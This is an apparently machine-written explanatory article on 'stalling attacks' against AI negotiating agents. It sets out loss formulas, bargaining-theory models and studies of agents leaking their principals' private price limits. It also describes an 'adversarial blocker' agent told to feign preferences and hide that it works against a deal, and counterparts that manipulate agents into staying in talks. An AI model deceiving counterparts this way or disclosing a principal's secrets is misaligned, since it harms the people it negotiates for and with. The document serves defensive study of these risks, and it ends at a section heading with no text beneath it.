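# Stalling attacks in automated negotiation, and how delay keeps a person from better offers

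## What is a stalling attack?

In a stalling attack, one side deliberately prolongs a negotiation so that the other loses time, money or better offers. People have long used this tactic on each other. When software negotiates for a person, it can go on answering messages for days without anyone noticing that the talks are making no progress, and the person's other offers may expire in the meantime.

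Suppose a buyer has a program negotiate for a certain model of used car. The program is talking to one seller, and a deal there would save her £600 against the price she would otherwise pay. A second seller has made an offer that would save her £400, but has other possible buyers and won't hold it indefinitely. Waiting may gain her another £200 if the first seller means to sell, but otherwise it only risks losing the £400. Her program may be unable to tell which is the case, because a seller who doesn't intend to sell can still send friendly messages, ask about the trade-in and promise a figure by tomorrow.

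### The parties and their terms

The buyer is the *principal*, the person or organisation the software negotiates for. The software is her *agent*, which makes, answers and accepts offers for her. An *AI agent* is an agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The *counterpart* is the party on the other side, whether human or software.

An *offer* is a set of terms that the other side can accept to make a deal. A *counteroffer* rejects those terms and proposes others. Much of what negotiators say to each other is neither. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading language models, using a simulator they built to send binding offers separately from ordinary messages. The distinction matters because a counterpart can stall by sending messages for a week without committing to a price.

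Each side also has a limit, the worst terms it would still accept. Economists call it the reservation price, which is the lowest price a seller would take or the highest a buyer would pay. The limit should depend on the *alternative*, the best other offer or course of action open to the principal if the talks end without a deal. Negotiation writers call this the outside option, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). In the car case, the alternative is the £400 offer, and while the buyer has it she has no reason to accept a smaller saving from the first seller. A sensible agent doesn't reveal its principal's limit or alternative to the other side. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain with an adversarial stranger, the instructions to the model mark the principal's bounds and fallback options as private.

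A *session* is one negotiation with one counterpart, from the first message to agreement, exit or expiry. In an *exclusive session*, the agent cannot or does not pursue other offers. A *deadline* is a time by which something has to happen, though it may not be firm. For example, an agent may plan to finish by Thursday but let a persuasive counterpart talk it into Saturday. A *hard time limit* is an end time for the session that is set in advance and enforced by something other than the agent's own judgement, and that the counterpart cannot extend.

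### Where the attack begins and ends

A *staller* is a counterpart that keeps a negotiation open without intending to agree, or in order to gain from the delay. A stalling attack can therefore end in a deal. The first seller may be willing to sell but drag things out until the second car has gone and the buyer has nowhere else to turn. She then gets a car, but on worse terms than she could have had.

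Honest delays can harm a person just as much as stalling. The negotiation-training company Karrass (2025) distinguishes bad-faith stalls from reasonably unavoidable delays, such as bank holidays and required inspections. The difference is the purpose, which an agent cannot observe. Even a false excuse is weak evidence of stalling when the counterpart is a language model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings, one agent explained its late reply by saying that life had got busy with a move to a new home. Anthropic thinks the model invented such details because it was playing the part of a person online. The two agents in that conversation eventually reached agreement.

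Hard bargaining is also slow, but the hard bargainer wants the deal, on better terms. A seller who spends three days refusing to go beyond a £450 saving has still made an offer the buyer can accept. The two tactics can be hard to tell apart. If one seller holds out because he thinks the car is worth more, and another because he knows the rival offer lapses on Friday, only the second is attacking, even though their messages might be identical.

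A negotiation can also go on without progress when nobody intends it. This is called *deadlock*, and it can happen between two honest AI agents.

Stalling differs from flooding, in which an attacker sends a computer so many requests that it runs out of capacity and stops serving anyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an unplanned flood, in which agents managing job queues sent 2.4 million requests in one run and the system accepted 117. Defenders can see a flood on a traffic graph. A staller may need only a few polite messages a day to use up the time available to negotiate.

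### A label without a literature

"Stalling attack" is a descriptive label and not yet a standard term. Several fields have related terms for parts of it, and two of those fields use "stalling" to mean something else.

In economics, Thanassoulis's *Optimal Stalling While Bargaining* explains stalling by disagreement over how likely a rival bidder is to appear. Each side waits for the other to revise its beliefs, and neither is attacking the other. In network security, the defender usually does the stalling. A tarpit is a decoy that keeps an intruder's connection open to waste the intruder's time, and *StallGrid* (2026) measured how long decoys of industrial control equipment could do this. The decoys that answered faster held their visitors longer. With one common protocol, a delay of 1.5 seconds was associated with 76 to 80 per cent more total stalling time than a delay of 3 seconds. Each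 decoy had its own internet address, so differences in their visitors may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a staller need not be slow to reply.

Research on teams of agents comes closer. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers a malicious or hijacked agent that can, among other things, delay a task indefinitely. But that agent is a member of the team and has accepted the work, whereas a counterpart in a negotiation has no obligation to answer the buyer.

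Among human negotiators, this idea is already known as "insincere negotiations", a term Kang (2018) introduced for talks in which at least one party feigns interest in a deal while pursuing something else, such as time or information. In Kang's experiments, the possibility of meeting such a negotiator was enough to change how people behaved, so insincere negotiators may also harm sincere ones.

The nearest thing to a staller in AI research is called an "adversarial blocker". In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several AI agents negotiate a package of terms worth at most 100 points to each of them. The researchers secretly give one agent a threshold above 100, so that no possible deal can satisfy it. They also give it a cover identity with plausible preferences and instruct it never to reveal that it is working against an agreement. This setup captures the staller's pretence very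 well, but it leaves out the loss of alternatives during the delay. When talks deadlock in the study, the honest parties still get their no-deal payoff, whereas the car buyer's fallback may have been sold.

### How far agents already negotiate for people

Car buyers already use AI agents, as in the example above. CarEdge, an American car-buying service, sells an AI negotiator that contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number, according to Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). By its own count, CarEdge (2026) had run 157,314 of these negotiations by 23 October 2026, including 2,193 in the latest week. Individuals also use general-purpose agents to negotiate. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* mentions a developer whose agent, built on the open-source system OpenClaw, negotiated $4,200 off the price of a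 car by email while he slept. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier contracts with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

Agents on both sides of the same deal are rarer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, treated a market in which consumers and merchants both send agents as a future setting. Anthropic then built a small one in Project Deal. For a week, agents for 69 Anthropic employees posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human approval. They agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. But these were colleagues with $100 each to spend, and Anthropic did not try to set up an adversarial market, so the result is weak evidence of how often stallers would appear in one.

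Businesses are cautious about using agents outside the laboratory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that firms keep their outward-facing agents on narrow tasks such as answering customer queries. Consumers have no compliance department, and their agents are starting to use those same services. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how to represent a client without crushing the other party before it sends its own agents into everyday haggling. In Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026), the car-trade commentator Yossi Levi forecasts that buyers' and dealers' agents will bargain directly by 2029.

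### Who would stall, and why

Karrass' *8 reasons the other party is stalling* (2011) is a trainer's checklist written for people, and it has no supporting data. It applies fairly well to software, although readers have to do some inferring to work out who would have each motive in a market of agents.

One reason to stall is to tie up a competitor's inventory. A trader who wants a rival's car off the market for a week could send a buyer's agent to show strong interest but never pay. Sellers can also stall to tie up customers. In the car example, the first seller gains if the buyer is still talking to him when the second seller gives up on her. A dealer with many cars to sell might stall every buyer who mentions a competitor.

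Another reason to stall is to gather information. The staller might be a dealer setting next month's prices, a competitor posing as a customer, or a firm that collects and sells market data. Its questions can sound routine. In a rental scenario from *Loyal Agents* (2026), a leasing office opens by asking the renter's agent when it hopes to finalise an agreement and whether it is exploring other properties. The renter must sign by 18 May and has nothing else lined up, so honest answers would reveal both the deadline and the lack of alternatives. These answers are especially valuable to a staller because they show how long the delay has to last and whether there is an alternative to destroy.

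A counterpart may also stall while it looks for a better deal. A seller's agent can keep one buyer interested while it approaches others, and return to her only if nobody offers more. Karrass describes a version from the housing market, in which a seller appears to accept an offer while quietly using it to seek higher ones. This is probably the most common motive, because it requires no ill will towards the buyer.

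The other reasons on the list apply more in some markets than in others. A company may prolong talks with a new supplier to gain leverage over its current one, or to prepare for serious talks later. A firm that owes refunds benefits from delaying the decision. Some negotiators stall to bring in a third party, and others to divert attention from something else. Karrass associates this last reason with diplomacy, and it has little relevance to the sale of a used car.

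### Four conditions

Karrass advises the victim to recognise the tactic and, if necessary, walk away, since nobody can force an unwilling party to agree. A stalling attack therefore works only if the agent does not walk away or does so too late, which can happen in four circumstances.

1. The session is exclusive. If the buyer's agent can talk to both sellers and accept the £400 offer at any moment, the first seller's delay holds up nothing.
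2. The alternative can disappear. Had the second seller promised to keep the offer open all year, a month of stalling would cost the buyer a month's wait and no more.
3. Stalling is cheap for the counterpart. A seller who had to pay a deposit, or give up an hour of a salesman's day for each exchange, would need a good reason to carry on.
4. Nothing forces an end. If the session closes on Thursday whatever the first seller writes, and the second offer lapses on Friday, the buyer still has a day in which to take it.

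If any one of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or becomes only a nuisance, so the possible defences are varied. Software changes the third condition most. A human salesman can stall only a few buyers at once, while a program can hold hundreds of conversations in the same afternoon. That capacity makes agents attractive to purchasing departments, and it would be equally useful to a staller.

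Software can also strengthen the fourth condition if the principal stops watching. A person who haggles for herself gets bored or annoyed, or remembers that the other car may be gone by the weekend. In Project Deal, the agents never checked back with their humans once trading had begun. Anthropic chose this arrangement for the experiment and expressly does not recommend it for real deployments.

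## How does delay turn into a loss for the person?

Delay costs the buyer money only when something she could have used becomes unavailable during the talks, or when the counterpart learns something it can use against her.

### What the buyer can lose

A session may be exclusive because a contract requires it, because the program handles only one conversation at a time, or because the agent judges that a deal is close and it can stop looking. In the last two cases, the buyer may not know that the session is exclusive. Exclusivity doesn't harm her by itself, but it exposes her to the other losses.

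Reserving money can cause a similar loss. If the agent has put most of her budget on hold for the first car, she can't pay for the second one even while it is still for sale. A hold can also outlast the session. If the bank takes three days to release the money, a buyer who walks away on Thursday can't spend it on another car until Sunday. A seller's agent that marks a car as reserved for a buyer who never pays will turn other buyers away.

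During the delay, the person's other offers can expire on a stated date, go to another buyer, or get worse because the seller raises the price. This is usually the largest loss and the easiest to put into a formula.

Delay also uses up the agent's own budget, though this is a smaller loss. Each reply takes a little computing time, and an agent with a cap on spending or messages may reach it without a deal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) allows each agent in SovereignNegotiation-Bench at most ten turns, and asking the principal for approval uses one. Zhu and colleagues found that AI agents can get stuck in long negotiation loops even without an attacker. The principal's attention is probably worth more than the computing time, especially if the agent keeps asking her to approve steps towards a deal that won't happen.

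### What the agent gives away

Talking also gives the counterpart chances to learn the principal's limit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent sells a used Honda. The owner asks $15,000, would take as little as $12,000, and tells the agent to hide both that minimum and the owner's eagerness to sell. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the owner would accept.

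Across 17 models that anyone can download, Liu found that agents disclosed their client's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. One agent was seeking a credit from a broadband company. It wrote that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint if she couldn't get at least $145, and the deal closed at $145.

Liu also measured how much such a sentence worsens the deal, by adding one that stated the principal's limit to the first message from each of two models. A deal at the limit scored 0, and the best deal a faithful agent could reach scored 1. When the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and the model hadn't already revealed the limit, the sentence lowered the score by about 0.3. The counterpart was a script that offers exactly the limit once the model reveals it, and concedes less if the model mentions a deadline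 or a lack of alternatives. Liu calls this script harsher than today's AI counterparts, which often fail to exploit a known limit.

An agent can reveal a lot without stating it. *MAGPIE* (2025), a privacy test for negotiating agents, required GPT-4, an older model, to work out which facts were private. GPT-4 disclosed 11 per cent of them in full and 48.8 per cent in part, with hints counted as partial disclosure.

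Even the offers can reveal the limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a formula raised each agent's offers towards a secret budget. Prediction programs that saw how the talks went estimated the budget closely in about 83 per cent of cases, against about 10 per cent for always guessing the average. The formula makes this fairly easy, because its final offer equals the budget. Still, a staller who gets one more concession will usually have a better idea of where the concessions stop. Adding random noise to the offers, Rani's proposed defence, cut the accuracy to between 33 and 40 per cent. It also made the talks about 1.4 times as long, which is a drawback if the counterpart is stalling.

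Longer conversations do not always reveal more private information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the personal details of invented people and compared conversations of one turn and six turns. With no privacy instructions, the longer conversations roughly tripled improper disclosure in one model, raised it by a factor of 1.4 in another and made no difference in a third. In nearly every model, the rate of disclosure peaked in the first turn or two. If negotiations follow the same pattern, a staller learns most of what it will learn early on, so leaving after an hour will protect the buyer's alternative offer more than her private information.

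Those secrets may also reach other agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied teams of cooperating agents and found that facts given to an authorised agent reached unauthorised ones up to 52 per cent of the time, with no attacker present. If sellers' agents share information similarly, the second seller could learn the buyer's limit too, and her £400 offer might get worse before it expired.

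### The loss formula

Suppose the alternative is worth A to the buyer, and she loses it at a constant rate of m per hour. A constant rate means that the risk in the next minute is the same however long the offer has already lasted. The chance that the offer survives T hours is then e^(−mT), where e is about 2.718. If her agent spends those hours with a staller and only then turns to the alternative, the average loss is

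A(1 − e^(−mT))

If A = £400 and m = 0.05, about five in every hundred such offers disappear within an hour, and the average offer lasts 20 hours. The buyer loses about £20 on average after a delay of 1 hour, £118 after 7 hours and £280 after 24. All the numbers for the car in this section are made up for illustration.

In any single case she loses either nothing or the whole £400. After 24 hours, the chance that she has lost it is 70 per cent. The first hour of delay costs her about £20 on average and the twenty-fourth about £6, because by then the offer has probably gone already. If the agent uses 10p of computing an hour, a day of delay adds £2.40, so an agent that tracks only its own spending will miss more than 99 per cent of the average loss.

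The risk can vary during the session. If the second seller's showroom closes overnight, few cars will sell then, and the sum of the hourly rates over the session replaces mT.

A buyer who wants one car loses the full £400 only if every equally good offer has gone. With n such offers, each with an independent risk of disappearing, the average loss is A(1 − e^(−mT))^n. A second £400 offer cuts the average loss from a seven-hour delay from £118 to £35. If the backup is worth a smaller amount B and disappears at the same rate, the average loss is (1 − e^(−mT))(A − Be^(−mT)). With a £300 backup, a seven-hour delay loses the buyer £56 on average. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a general rise in car prices could spoil both offers at once.

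Suppose the buyer has one alternative at a time and, after losing it, finds another of equal value at a rate of r per hour. The average loss is then A × m/(m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r)T)). If m and r are both 0.05, the loss levels off at £200, because in the long run she has an alternative half the time. Stalling does the most harm where replacements are rare, as with an unusual car or a flat in a particular street.

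If the second seller guarantees the offer until a **fixed expiry time**, say 20 hours away, the person loses nothing before then and £400 afterwards. An agent that knows the expiry time can leave in the nineteenth hour and lose nothing, but a staller that knows it can tell exactly how long it has to keep talking.

| Average loss on a £400 alternative (illustrative) | 1 hour | 7 hours | 24 hours |
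|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One offer, constant risk | £20 | £118 | £280 |
| With a £300 backup | £6 | £56 | £216 |
| With a second £400 offer | £1 | £35 | £195 |
| Replacements arrive at 0.05 per hour | £19 | £101 | £182 |
| One offer, firm for 20 hours | £0 | £0 | £400 |

### Why the attack can feed itself

The first seller's deal would save the buyer £600. Each hour her agent has to decide whether to wait for it. Let q be the chance, in the agent's estimation, that he will close the deal within the next hour. If he doesn't, the agent still has the second offer, whose average value has fallen from £400 to about £380. Waiting is better than leaving when

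600q + 380(1 − q) > 400

which is true when q is above 9 per cent.

After 24 hours, if the agent can't check whether the second car is still for sale, leaving is worth only about £120 on average. By the same comparison, waiting another hour is now better if q is above roughly 1 per cent, even though the first seller has done nothing to earn more trust. If the agent learns that the second car has gone, any chance of a deal that covers the cost of the messages is a reason to stay.

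An agent should lower q as promises fail, but that may not be enough to make it leave. Suppose q starts at 10 per cent and falls steadily to 2 per cent over the day. The agent still stays for all 24 hours, because the minimum q that justifies staying falls faster than q does.

People can wait too long even when they know the prize is shrinking. In *Factors affecting entrapment in waiting situations*, Rubin and Brockner (1975) offered 72 students a cash jackpot for solving a crossword. The students needed a dictionary for the hardest words and had to wait in line for it while the jackpot fell, but it never came. Many waited too long, especially when the jackpot fell slowly, when they had no chart of its decline, or when the researchers told them they were first in line instead of third. A staller can create similar conditions by keeping each delay short and always promising an answer soon.

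Interruptions may help people avoid entrapment. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) regularly stopped some participants to ask whether they wanted to continue. Participants who weren't interrupted became more entrapped in one experiment but not in the other.

AI agents don't necessarily share these habits. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which people stick with a goal long after they should have dropped it. Most of the models differed from the human pattern. But the car buyer's agent can still get stuck if it compares the options it has at the moment and trusts the seller somewhat too much.

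This is why it helps to fix the exit rule before the talks begin, while the £400 offer is still available and the buyer can weigh it against the whole session rather than one low-risk hour at a time. Committing to wait a full day is worthwhile only if the first seller has at least a 58 per cent chance of closing in that time. An agent that assumes a 10 per cent chance every hour is in effect assuming a 92 per cent chance for the day, which the buyer might well question if she saw the figure. A rule such as "leave after seven hours without a binding offer" also requires the agent to leave in the eighth hour whether or not the second car has gone.

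### What the staller gains

If someone else buys the second car, that person gets the bargain the buyer missed. The first seller, who stalled, gains only if he can take advantage of her weaker position or if the delay helps him in some other way.

Sometimes he gains as much as she loses. While the second offer stands, he has to offer her a saving of at least £400. Once that offer has gone, she may accept a saving of £100, which leaves her £300 worse off and gives him a price £300 higher. *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies*, in the *American Economic Review*, supports the general point with a model of two parties dividing a sum while one party's outside option changes. When that party is tempted to leave, the other side does best by gradually promising it a larger share and more time to explore the option. The other side also expects to do worse when the outside option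 is better, so even a counterpart that sincerely wants a deal would benefit if the alternative disappeared.

In other cases the gain is much smaller. Suppose the first seller keeps the buyer waiting for a day because there is a one-in-ten chance that someone else will pay him £200 more. The delay is worth £20 to him and costs her £280, or 14 times as much.

A saboteur may even accept a loss to harm someone else. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* describes a measure of such attacks from blockchain research, the griefing factor, which is the harm to the victim divided by the harm to the attacker. A staller who spends £2 on messages, gains nothing and costs the buyer £118 has a griefing factor of 59.

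A staller decides based on its own costs and gains, so it may stall to make a few pounds even if the delay loses the buyer an offer worth hundreds. A small charge for delay could therefore deter a staller that only wants money, even if the charge were far less than the buyer's potential loss.

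## Why would a counterpart gain from delay?

A counterpart can gain from delay even when it wants a deal, because the side that loses less by waiting usually gets better terms. Bargaining theorists have worked out when this leads to actual delay, mostly using models in which both sides negotiate sincerely.

### Patience and the price

The usual starting point is the game of alternating offers that Rubinstein (1982) analysed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players divide a sum of money. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or waits a round and proposes a different one. The game has no last round, but each player values money in the next round at a fraction of the same money now. This fraction is the player's *discount factor*. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 values £100 next round at £95 now.

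Let d1 be the first mover's discount factor and d2 the second mover's. The first mover should offer exactly what the second could get by waiting, because the second would refuse less and the first has no reason to give more. If the first mover keeps a share x when proposing, and the second keeps y when proposing, then

1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x

Solving these gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

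In the car example, suppose the first seller's lowest acceptable price would save the buyer £1,000. They have that £1,000 to divide, and the seller proposes first. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, he keeps about 51 per cent, slightly more than half because he moves first. If hers is 0.80, perhaps because she needs a car to get to work, he keeps 83 per cent and she accepts £167. She could reject this and propose a split that gives her £208 in the next round, but that is worth only £167 to her now.

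| Seller's discount factor (moves first) | Buyer's discount factor | Seller keeps | Buyer keeps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | £513 | £487 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | £833 | £167 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | £208 | £792 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | £840 | £160 |

In the last row, the buyer loses 5 per cent and the seller 1 per cent with each round of waiting. Both sides seem patient, but the ratio between these losses matters more than their size.

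In all four cases the players agree in the first round, because each can work out what another round would bring and neither would gain from it. The patient side is better off because it could wait, even though it never has to. In real talks neither side can look up the other's discount factor, so a seller might delay for a while just to show that he can wait.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount. The player who makes the first offer takes everything if their cost is lower than the other player's. If their cost is higher, they keep only an amount equal to the other player's cost. Suppose a seller using software and a buyer are dividing £1,000, and each round costs the seller £1 and the buyer £2. The seller gets the whole £1,000 if he makes the first offer, and £999 if the buyer does. Real bargains are rarely so lopsided, but the example shows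 why cheap automated conversation could give its user bargaining power as well as convenience.

Even a deadline doesn't cause delay if both sides know it. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006) give a two-round example in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*. In the second round, the second player could demand everything that is left. The first player foresees this and offers that amount straight away, and the second accepts. However, *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) points out that people often settle lawsuits just before a deadline, which many classic models with a known end can't explain. The paper attributes this to negotiators' imperfect memories. Most other explanations drop the assumption that both sides know everything, or let one side benefit from the wait.

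### When one side gains during the talks

In Rubinstein's game, waiting hurts both players. *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1993) studies talks in which one side gains as time passes and the other loses. Its main example is an imagined hijacking, in which the hijackers gain publicity as the talks go on. It also mentions a company that fights a ban on advertising a harmful product, and sells more of it the longer the case lasts. In an earlier paper, Kraus and Wilkenfeld applied the idea to software agents that have to share a resource, where one agent keeps using the resource until they agree.

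The model has these assumptions:

- On receiving an offer, a side can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or end the talks.
- Each round without a deal brings one side a fixed gain and the other a fixed loss.
- If the talks are going to break down, the losing side prefers this to happen early, and the gaining side prefers it to happen late.
- Both sides consider endless talks the worst outcome.
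- At the start, at least one possible deal is better for the losing side than leaving. Whenever such a deal exists, the gaining side also prefers it to a walkout in the next round.
- Both sides know all of this, and they keep any agreement they make.

The side that gains from delay hardly prolongs the negotiation, because its gains stop if the losing side leaves. It therefore offers a deal just good enough to keep the losing side from leaving. The two agree in the first round if the gaining side makes the first offer, or if the losing side does and loses clearly more per round than the other side gains. Otherwise they agree in the second round.

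The one-round delay occurs because waiting can benefit both sides. Suppose one firm earns £50 a day from a shared machine during the talks, while a second firm loses £30 a day. If tomorrow's deal gives the second firm £40 more than today's would, each firm ends up £10 better off by waiting. The delay doesn't last longer because the second firm can still walk out.

This result is reassuring only for an agent that is free and willing to leave. In an exclusive session with no exit rule, the side that gains from delay has little reason to settle while its gains continue. Kraus and Wilkenfeld also doubted that real talks would end so quickly, and expected delays when the two sides lacked full information about each other.

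Longer delays are possible even with full information. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the two sides play a separate game in every round without a deal, which determines what they earn in the meantime. Fully rational sides may delay agreement if both are patient enough. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs available during the disagreement, not on the discount factor, which measures patience. This suggests that changing what a counterpart earns during the talks would shorten them more than making it less patient would. But some versions of the game allow only immediate agreement.

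### Waiting for the other side's deadline

Private deadlines can make both sides wait. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed two agents that divide a sum and can make or accept offers at any moment. Each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. The only equilibrium outcome is that both wait until the first deadline, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything to the other.

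Suppose the buyer must have a car by Friday and the seller must sell by the following Wednesday. Neither makes a serious offer until Friday, when she pays the most she is willing to pay and he gains the whole £1,000. By then her only alternative is no deal, which is no better for her.

The buyer would not do better by offering to split the £1,000 on Tuesday. An agent with a late deadline would expect to get everything by waiting, so her offer suggests that her deadline is close, and the seller should refuse and wait. If he accepts, she learns that he was short of time too, and that she could have got more by holding out. Sandholm and Vulkan show that this reasoning rules out every split in which both sides get something.

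In most cases, the deadlines completely override discounting. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 has a large advantage over a buyer with 0.80 in Rubinstein's game, but he would still lose everything here if his deadline came first. An agent's attitude to risk usually makes no difference either. Sandholm and Vulkan also designed a protocol that produces the same outcome and in which an agent's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other agent does.

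Both agents in this model want a deal, but to an observer they would both seem to be stalling. A counterpart that makes no serious offer for days may be protecting itself, so the delay is poor evidence of bad faith.

The theorem assumes that deadlines are firm and private, since an agent that could extend its own deadline wouldn't have to give in. It also assumes that no rule forces either side to make an offer before it wants to, and that the negotiation is only about dividing a sum, so neither side can concede on price in return for something it values more, such as earlier delivery. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, also assume that both agents know the size of the sum and how likely each possible deadline is.

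Adding an alternative to the model would change the buyer's limit. If the second seller's offer, which would save her £400, is still open on Friday, she won't accept a smaller saving, and the first seller can take at most £600. If that offer lapsed on Thursday, he can take the full £1,000. He therefore gains another £400 by outlasting her alternative as well as her deadline.

In experiments, people with limited time mostly agree close to the deadline and sometimes miss it, as Hurkens and Vulkan (2006) note in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*. This fits the predicted timing, but it isn't evidence that one side gives up everything.

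In their own model, Fatima and colleagues give the agents less information. Each agent assigns private probabilities to two possible deadlines and two possible limits for its opponent. Neither knows whether the other gains or loses as time passes.

If both agents lose from delay, they agree near the start. But if either gains from it, that agent makes no acceptable offer until the earlier deadline, so they don't agree before then. In both cases, the agent with the later deadline gets the whole surplus on price. Discounting matters more here than in Sandholm and Vulkan's model because it can lead the agents to agree earlier.

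A counterpart that gains from delay has to guess how long it can wait. In one set of simulations, the buyer gained from delay but didn't know which of two deadlines the seller had. Waiting for the later deadline was better on average when the chance that the seller had the earlier one was no more than about 30 per cent. If the buyer waited and the seller had the earlier deadline, the seller left and neither got a deal. So a counterpart that sincerely wants an agreement may still rationally risk losing it by waiting.

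### Waiting for someone else

A counterpart may also wait because it hopes to meet a better customer. In Hurkens and Vulkan's model, a market pairs buyers and sellers at random in every round. Those who don't agree return to the market and meet someone new, with one fewer round before their deadline. The two traders in each pair know each other's deadlines, and traders with later deadlines do better on average.

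When two traders with late deadlines meet, they may delay a deal because each would rather look for a partner who is running out of time. If each expects to get £550 out of £1,000 by going back to the market, no split of the £1,000 satisfies both. Hurkens and Vulkan show that a marketplace can remove this delay by pairing traders who have the same deadline, and that traders free to choose would all use such a marketplace.

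In that model, a trader who hopes for a better deal leaves, so the other trader is free to look elsewhere too. A seller who stalls can search for a better deal while he keeps the buyer talking, without freeing her to do the same.

The threat of a bidding war normally encourages a quick deal, but Thanassoulis describes an exception, in which the two sides disagree about how likely a rival is to appear. Suppose the seller thinks another buyer will probably appear this week, and the buyer thinks this unlikely. The seller asks for a high price and the buyer refuses. The buyer expects the seller to become more reasonable as the days pass without a rival, while the seller expects the buyer to start worrying. Stalling occurs under a wider range of conditions when the market is busier and when the two sides lose less by waiting. If agents reduce those losses in busy online markets, more of this sincere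 stalling is likely.

Optimism about one's own bargaining power can have the same effect. In *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, each side may expect to get most of the sum in a last-minute deal, so no earlier offer can satisfy both. They wait until just before the deadline, which may lose them half the gain from trade.

### When an alternative changes the bargain

A seller doesn't always gain when a buyer's alternative disappears. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two predictions of how an alternative affects a deal. The conventional method gives each side the value of its alternative and then divides the rest. Their own analysis predicts that an alternative has no effect unless the person would leave to take it, and this prediction performed well against the conventional one in their experiment.

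Suppose two equally patient sides would split the £1,000 roughly in half, and the buyer has an alternative worth £400. The conventional method gives her the £400 plus half of the remaining £600, or £700. By Binmore and colleagues' reasoning, she still gets about £500, because the seller knows she wouldn't give up £500 to take £400. If her alternative were worth £600, her threat to leave would be believable, and the seller would have to offer her £600.

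A seller who stalls until the buyer's alternative has gone therefore gains nothing on price in the £400 case and about £100 in the £600 case. Stalling is most profitable against someone in a hurry, who needs the alternative most. If the buyer has a discount factor of 0.80 against the seller's 0.95, she would get only £167 without an alternative. The £400 offer protects her from that, and the seller gains £233 if it disappears.

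This reasoning assumes that the seller knows what the buyer's alternative is worth. Chang studied a seller who doesn't know the value of the alternative or how much the buyer values the goods. Under the bargaining rules that are best for the seller, the two sometimes delay agreement, even if the alternative arrives almost immediately. So keeping the alternative secret, which is usually sensible, may prolong talks even when neither side is stalling.

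An alternative can also hurt the person who has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller facing buyers who value the goods differently. A buyer who can't pay much may answer slowly to show that she isn't bluffing. If the seller can sell elsewhere, this signal becomes harder to send. Buyers who could pay more then have less reason to accept his first offer, and he ends up worse off.

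### When delay is the goal

Most of these models assume that both sides want a deal. *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) states that both agents prefer any possible agreement to none. In Kraus and Wilkenfeld's model, even the side that gains every round considers endless talks the worst outcome. These counterparts delay to get a better agreement, but a counterpart paid to block the buyer may not want one.

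Suppose a rival pays the first seller £10 for every hour he keeps the buyer talking, and sending messages costs him £1 an hour. If he expects to hold her attention for another 24 hours, continuing is worth £216 to him, so he will refuse any deal today that gives him less. If he thinks he can keep her for a week, continuing is worth £1,512. That is more than the £1,000 they have to divide, so no price could persuade him to settle now.

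These figures are for a seller who gives up the sale by stalling. If the buyer will still want the car at the end of the week, he can collect the payments and then sell it to her, so he will stall for any payment that covers his costs and the risk of losing her.

In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, the waiting ends as soon as one side concedes everything, because that is what the other side was waiting for. A paid blocker with no car to sell, however, can't accept even the buyer's best offer, so he will ask another question or promise an answer tomorrow. He learns from her concession only that she is still interested. She might therefore be able to tell a blocker from a hard bargainer by making an offer at her limit, but a sincere seller would accept it, and she would have given away the whole £1,000.

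A threat to leave also has a different effect here than in Kraus and Wilkenfeld's model, where it has to produce a deal because the side that gains from delay can keep the other from leaving only with an acceptable offer. If the blocker expects her to leave after seven hours, continuing is worth £63 to him instead of £216. But if the agent also considers ordinary messages, he can try to keep it there with a promise, which costs him almost nothing.

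## Do AI agents know when to leave, and can they be kept talking?

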